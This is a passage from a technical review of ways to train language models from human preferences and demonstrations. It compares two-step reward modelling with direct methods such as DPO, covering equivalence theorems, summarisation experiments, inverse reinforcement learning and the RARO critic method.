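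Σ log σ(β log[π(τ⁺)/π_ref(τ⁺)] − β log[π(τ⁻)/π_ref(τ⁻)]), summed over comparisons

This is an ordinary classification problem. It needs no separate reward model and no new responses.

The two routes give the same policy in the small problem. Suppose β is 1, a bonus for randomness replaces the reference policy, and people compare the three responses many times. They prefer "short" to "long, then y" 73.1% of the time, prefer "long, then x" to "long, then y" at the same rate, and split evenly between "short" and "long, then x". A reward model trained on these comparisons learns that "short" and "long, then x" are each worth 1 more than "long, then y", and soft optimisation gives the three responses probabilities of 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155 respectively. The direct method fits a policy whose log-probabilities differ by the same amounts, which gives the same three probabilities.

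### When the two routes must agree

Swamy and colleagues prove that this agreement is general under idealised conditions. Their Theorem 2.2 covers the version without a reference policy. It assumes that both optimisations are exact and that the two classes match, meaning that the available rewards are exactly the log-probabilities that the available policies give to whole responses. The proof is short:

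1. The reward model and the direct method then maximise the same likelihood over the same set of functions, so the best reward is the log-probability of the best policy.
2. Soft optimisation of a reward finds the available policy closest, in KL divergence from the learner's distribution, to one that gives responses probabilities proportional to exp(r(τ)).
3. When r(τ) is the log-probability of an available policy, that policy is already a perfect match, so training returns it.

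Theorem 2.3 adds the reference policy. RLHF and DPO then give the same result if the classes match and the policy class contains the policies that would be best without any restriction. Neither theorem depends on how many comparisons people made or which responses they compared.

Theorem 2.4 concerns demonstrations. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, treats each expert response as preferred to one the model wrote. Swamy and colleagues consider a variant that uses fresh responses from the current model and a linear loss, and show that its average update equals that of supervised fine-tuning. The model's own responses contribute nothing on average because probabilities add up to one. If the model picks x with probability q and y otherwise, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to q is 1/q for x and −1/(1 − q) for y, and these average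 to q · 1/q − (1 − q)/(1 − q) = 0. Unlike the other two theorems, this one makes no assumption about reward or policy classes.

### A controlled comparison on summaries

Swamy and colleagues then tested whether the two routes agree in practice. They used Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts in at most 53 tokens. They fine-tuned the models on about 117,000 demonstrations and trained on about 93,000 human comparisons.

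To stop differences between algorithms from affecting the result, the researchers used DPO with the same settings for both routes and varied only the comparisons it learned from. On the direct route, DPO learned from the human comparisons. On the two-step route, they fitted a reward model to those same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model with one extra layer to output a score. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO learned from the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries.

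GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts, and the researchers repeated each training run with three random seeds. The two-step route did clearly better, although both routes took the same number of training steps. Its win rate stayed roughly 10 to 12 points higher when the researchers varied the number of human comparisons. A round of the two-step method also improved a model already trained with DPO, without any new human data. This second improvement appeared in the training objective as well as in GPT-4o's verdicts, so it did not merely reflect GPT-4o's preferences.

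The theorems assume exact optimisation, so at least one of their conditions must fail in practice. Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations before offering their own.

| Possible reason for the gap | Evidence against it as the full explanation |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own responses are more useful to learn from | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the same human data, so they add no information |
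| Direct methods fail to stay close to the reference policy | Both routes used the same penalty, and earlier work found that strengthening it for DPO did not close the gap |
| Extra responses make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the number of training examples barely improved the win rate |
| Reward models can learn from more varied data | A further two-step round still helped when all the comparisons came from one model |
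| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar responses | They also did better on familiar ones, which this explanation leaves unexplained |

The first row is an argument about information, and it doesn't rule out a practical benefit. The third test is also limited because the original set of posts may already have been large enough to provide most of that benefit.

In the fourth row's test, the fine-tuned model wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o chose between them. The two routes performed about equally well when both started from that same model. The reward model was then only relabelling the kind of summaries that the direct route already had. This suggests that some of the original gap came from training on the model's own summaries, which a reward model makes possible by labelling them. The later round that did help also used fresh summaries, written by a model that had since improved.

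For the last row, the researchers compared three ways of scoring a response: an ordinary reward model, the sum of a policy's log-probabilities, and DPO's version, which subtracts the reference policy's log-probabilities from that sum. The ordinary reward model was the best at predicting unseen human choices, and DPO's version was the worst. The three ranked in the same order when the researchers used each to pick the best of many new summaries.

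### When checking is easier than producing

Swamy and colleagues conclude that a reward helps most when checking an answer is easier than producing one. In their maze example, a few comparisons can teach a learner that routes reaching the exit without crossing a wall are better than all others. To learn the policy directly, the learner would need to know the best direction in every cell.

They extend their earlier argument about simple reward classes to neural networks, where the reward model and the policy are often the same size. In principle, the learner then has as many rewards to choose from as policies. But training tends to find simple functions without needing more examples, so a simple reward should be easier to learn than the complicated policy that is optimal for it. Their Theorem 3.1 states that fitting a reward from a simple set and then optimising it gives the same result as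 direct maximum likelihood over the policies that those rewards produce. The theorem requires the policy class to contain the chosen reward's soft-optimal policy, and the simple set to contain the log-probability reward of the best directly fitted policy. A direct method could therefore do as well if it considered only the policies that simple rewards produce, but they know of no practical way to impose this restriction except by taking the two steps.

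DPO writes the reward in terms of a policy, but this does not avoid the difficulty, because the log-probabilities of tokens behave like action values, which also depend on later choices. Converting between a policy and its action values takes only a logarithm or an exponential, but computing either from a reward requires planning.

There is some evidence that checking summaries is the easier task. A reward model much smaller than the language model was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one of equal size, and a much larger one was no better. The researchers also designed two tasks on which their explanation predicts that the gap should disappear:

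- **Two-word summaries.** The model could write at most five tokens, so there was little to plan and producing a summary was about as simple as judging one. GPT-4o supplied the comparisons and judged the results on 6,000 posts. The two-step round improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most.
- **Matching a reference.** The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a particular human summary. An accurate reward would have to contain the human summary for every post, and a model that knew those could simply copy them. The two-step round brought no improvement. Another pass of DPO over the original data raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

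These predictions could have failed. But very short responses also give a model fewer chances to diverge from its training data, which would reduce the benefit of training on its own responses. In the second task, the reward model could not determine the reference summary for a new post, so its rankings may have been poor.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also finds that DPO-style scores often rank responses less accurately than an ordinary reward model, but it disputes part of the explanation. It proves that a policy can learn to check answers without learning to produce correct ones. A DPO-style score can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin of δ even if the probability of a correct answer rises by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If δ/β = 1 and the reference model is right once in a million attempts,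 the new model can rank answers perfectly and still be right less than three times in a million.

One experiment tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. A Pythia model with a billion parameters, trained with the DPO-style score, told valid from invalid routes 99.3% of the time on new networks, but it could not produce a single valid route. An ordinary reward model told them apart 98.0% of the time.

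Razin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of DPO-style scores to their dependence on exact wording. They trained an ordinary reward model and a DPO-style model to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, then paraphrased the responses. The ordinary reward model still ranked every pair correctly, while the DPO-style score ranked only about 2% correctly. When the subject changed instead, for example from general chat to mathematics, the DPO-style score did as well as the ordinary reward model or better.

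These experiments measure how well a score ranks responses, without training a policy on it. They undermine the claim that DPO-style scores are inaccurate because the model must also learn to write. They don't show that the two steps are unnecessary, since the Hamiltonian result also shows that a model fitted directly can rank answers almost perfectly and still be unable to write one.

### From preferences to demonstrations

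Almost all of this evidence concerns preferences. A learner can see from a comparison that one response is worse than another, but a demonstration contains only what the expert wrote. In the small problem, a person comparing the responses can say directly that y is worse, whereas an observer of demonstrations has to infer it from how rarely the expert picks y. The experiments on summaries therefore don't show whether a reward inferred from demonstrations would help.

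In 2024, *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues) and *Inverse-RLignment* (Hao Sun and Mihaela van der Schaar) applied the idea to demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues cite both as cases where interactive training outperformed ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The 2025 survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* describes Sun and van der Schaar's approach as learning a reward model from expert demonstrations instead of pairwise comparisons. Their reward model, a classifier, worked well for choosing the best of several responses. This selection improves what the user receives without training a new policy, so it tests the reward but not the complete two-step method.

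### A reward taken from the fine-tuned model

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, started from the log-policy reward of a fine-tuned model, which they justify by the link between cloning and IQ-Learn. This gives every token a reward, but log-probabilities are never positive, so a learner that simply adds them up is better off stopping early. To correct for this, they subtract the log-probability that the same model gave each token halfway through fine-tuning:

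r(s, a) = log π_final(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

This rewards tokens that became more likely during the second half of fine-tuning. Suppose that in the second state of the small problem, the halfway model picks x with probability 0.6 and the final model picks it with probability 0.731. A learner that maximises this reward, with a KL penalty of weight 1 for diverging from the final model, will pick x with probability 0.83. It moves further in the direction of fine-tuning, past the expert's own frequency. As with greedy training, this helps only if the expert's choices of y are mistakes.

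Li and colleagues tested the method on four pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used 100,000 demonstrations from the public Open-Orca dataset and added no new prompts in the second step. The table gives win rates against the fine-tuned model on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, with GPT-4o as the judge. Ties count as half a win, so a score of 50 means no improvement.

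| Second step | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPIN | 55.2 | 55.5 | 58.3 | 58.6 |
| Difference reward, token by token | 60.6 | 57.3 | 61.0 | 66.7 |
| Difference reward, all at the end | 57.9 | 55.9 | 46.6 | 65.6 |
| Log-policy reward alone | 49.8 | 46.6 | 44.5 | 50.6 |
| Log-policy reward with value terms | 58.8 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 63.5 |

With the difference reward given token by token, all four models also beat their fine-tuned versions on two other sets of prompts. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, the gains were 0.22 to 0.46 points.

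The log-policy reward alone brought no real improvement on AlpacaEval and made every model worse on the other tests. This fits the theory that the log-policy reward contains no information beyond what is already in the cloned policy. But the rewards in the last two rows differ only by potential shaping, which shouldn't change the best policy, yet adding the value terms raised the win rate by 8 to 13 points. The difference must come from how training proceeds or from how the values behave at the end of a response.

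The timing of the reward matters in a similar way. Giving the difference reward all at once at the end doesn't change its total or the average direction of an ordinary policy update, because the rewards a learner has already collected don't depend on its next token. But it makes each update noisier, and on Mistral this change in timing alone turned a gain into a loss. A good part of the method's success therefore seems to come from making reinforcement learning more stable, and less from knowledge about what the expert wanted.

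SPIN is a partial check on the other explanations, since it also trains the model further on its own responses, but without a separate reward. It beat supervised fine-tuning on every win-rate test, with win rates from 51.4% to 58.7%. The exact equivalence in Theorem 2.4 doesn't apply to the original SPIN, whose loss is not linear. The difference reward beat SPIN and a related self-imitation method in all twelve win-rate comparisons, though its lead over the better of the two was sometimes only about one point. Li and colleagues did not compare the difference reward with a model that had received more supervised fine-tuning, so extra training may account for part of the gain.

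### Reasoning that the demonstrations leave out

The largest gains come from tasks where the model benefits from working through a problem before it answers, but the demonstrations contain only final answers. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, explain why this makes direct fitting difficult. The likelihood of an expert's answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it:

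π(answer | question) = Σ π(reasoning, answer | question), summed over all possible reasoning

Nobody can calculate this sum for long reasoning. The two steps are another way to try to maximize the same likelihood. The learner fits a reward that depends only on the question and the answer, and reinforcement learning then finds reasoning that leads to answers with high reward. They therefore argue for a reward on computational grounds, and don't claim that it contains information the demonstrations lack.

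In Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), a single language model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons and answers a question. As the critic, it sees that answer next to the expert's, without being told which is which, and either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for labeling correctly, and the policy earns one when the critic labels its answer as the expert's. Both earn a smaller reward for a tie. Without the tie option, the critic would have to guess once the policy's answers were as good as the expert's, and its guesses would make the policy's reward noisy.

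Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four whole numbers to make 24. DeepMath contains general mathematics problems. In the poetry task, GPT-5 judged whether each poem was better than the expert's. All entries are percentages, and the column headings give the number of parameters.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5 billion | DeepMath, 1.5 billion | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poetry wins, 7 billion |
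| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 2.0 | 29.6 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7 | 35.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning with added reasoning | 12.5 | 34.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| Repeated DPO, expert's answer preferred | 40.4 | 33.0 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| Reward for making the expert's answer likely | 2.2 | 37.7 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7 | 50.9 | 66.2 | – |

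RARO beat every other method that had only demonstrations, and on Countdown it came close to training with a program that checks answers. However, the comparison with supervised fine-tuning overstates what the inferred reward contributes, because the fine-tuned model learned to answer without reasoning. Its Countdown score stayed at 40.7% regardless of how many tokens it could use. RARO scored 33.1% with 256 tokens, less than fine-tuning, and 61.3% with 4,096, so much of its advantage depends on having enough tokens to reason.

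A fairer comparison is with a method that rewards the model for making the expert's answer likely. The model also learns from reasoning it generates, and its reward is the log-probability, or a related measure, that it assigns to the expert's answer after that reasoning. This optimises the likelihood fairly directly, without a separate critic. With the larger model, RARO scored 8.2 points higher on DeepMath, which suggests the learned critic adds something beyond what the model gains by learning from its own reasoning. On Countdown the gap was over 50 points, but Cai and colleagues suspect the untrained model's reasoning was too poor for its probabilities to be informative.

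The experiments used the same number of practice responses and other settings across methods where possible. Supervised fine-tuning uses no practice responses, so it was not compared with RARO at equal computing power. A learned critic is not enough by itself. On DeepMath with the smallest model, RARO's score fell from 41.3% to 35.9% when the critic could not reason, to 36.9% when it judged each answer alone, and to 35.4% when it no longer trained on older answers. All three lower scores are close to the 35.7% from supervised fine-tuning, with a standard error of about two points.

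The results only partly support the idea that rewards help when checking an answer is easier than producing one. Countdown fits this idea well, since its answers can be checked with simple arithmetic. But Cai and colleagues chose DeepMath because checking an answer often means solving the problem from scratch, and RARO still helped. During training, the critic receives the expert's answer along with the policy's, which may make its task much easier than checking a single answer.

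Unlike GAIL's final discriminator, the critic also remained useful after training. When the smallest model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose between them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 41.3% with a single attempt to 53.6%. Generating the extra answers and running the tournament takes more computation.

A critic that learns to recognise the expert may pick up on style instead of correctness. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this for demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. It counts the model's own reasoning as a good example if it reaches the expert's answer, and as a bad example otherwise. It also adds deliberate errors to some of the expert's reasoning and counts the altered versions as bad examples, so that the critic cannot rely on the expert's style. Checking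 answers is an imperfect test, since flawed reasoning can reach the right one. Because the critic learns partly from this check, it is also harder to credit any improvement to the inferred reward alone.
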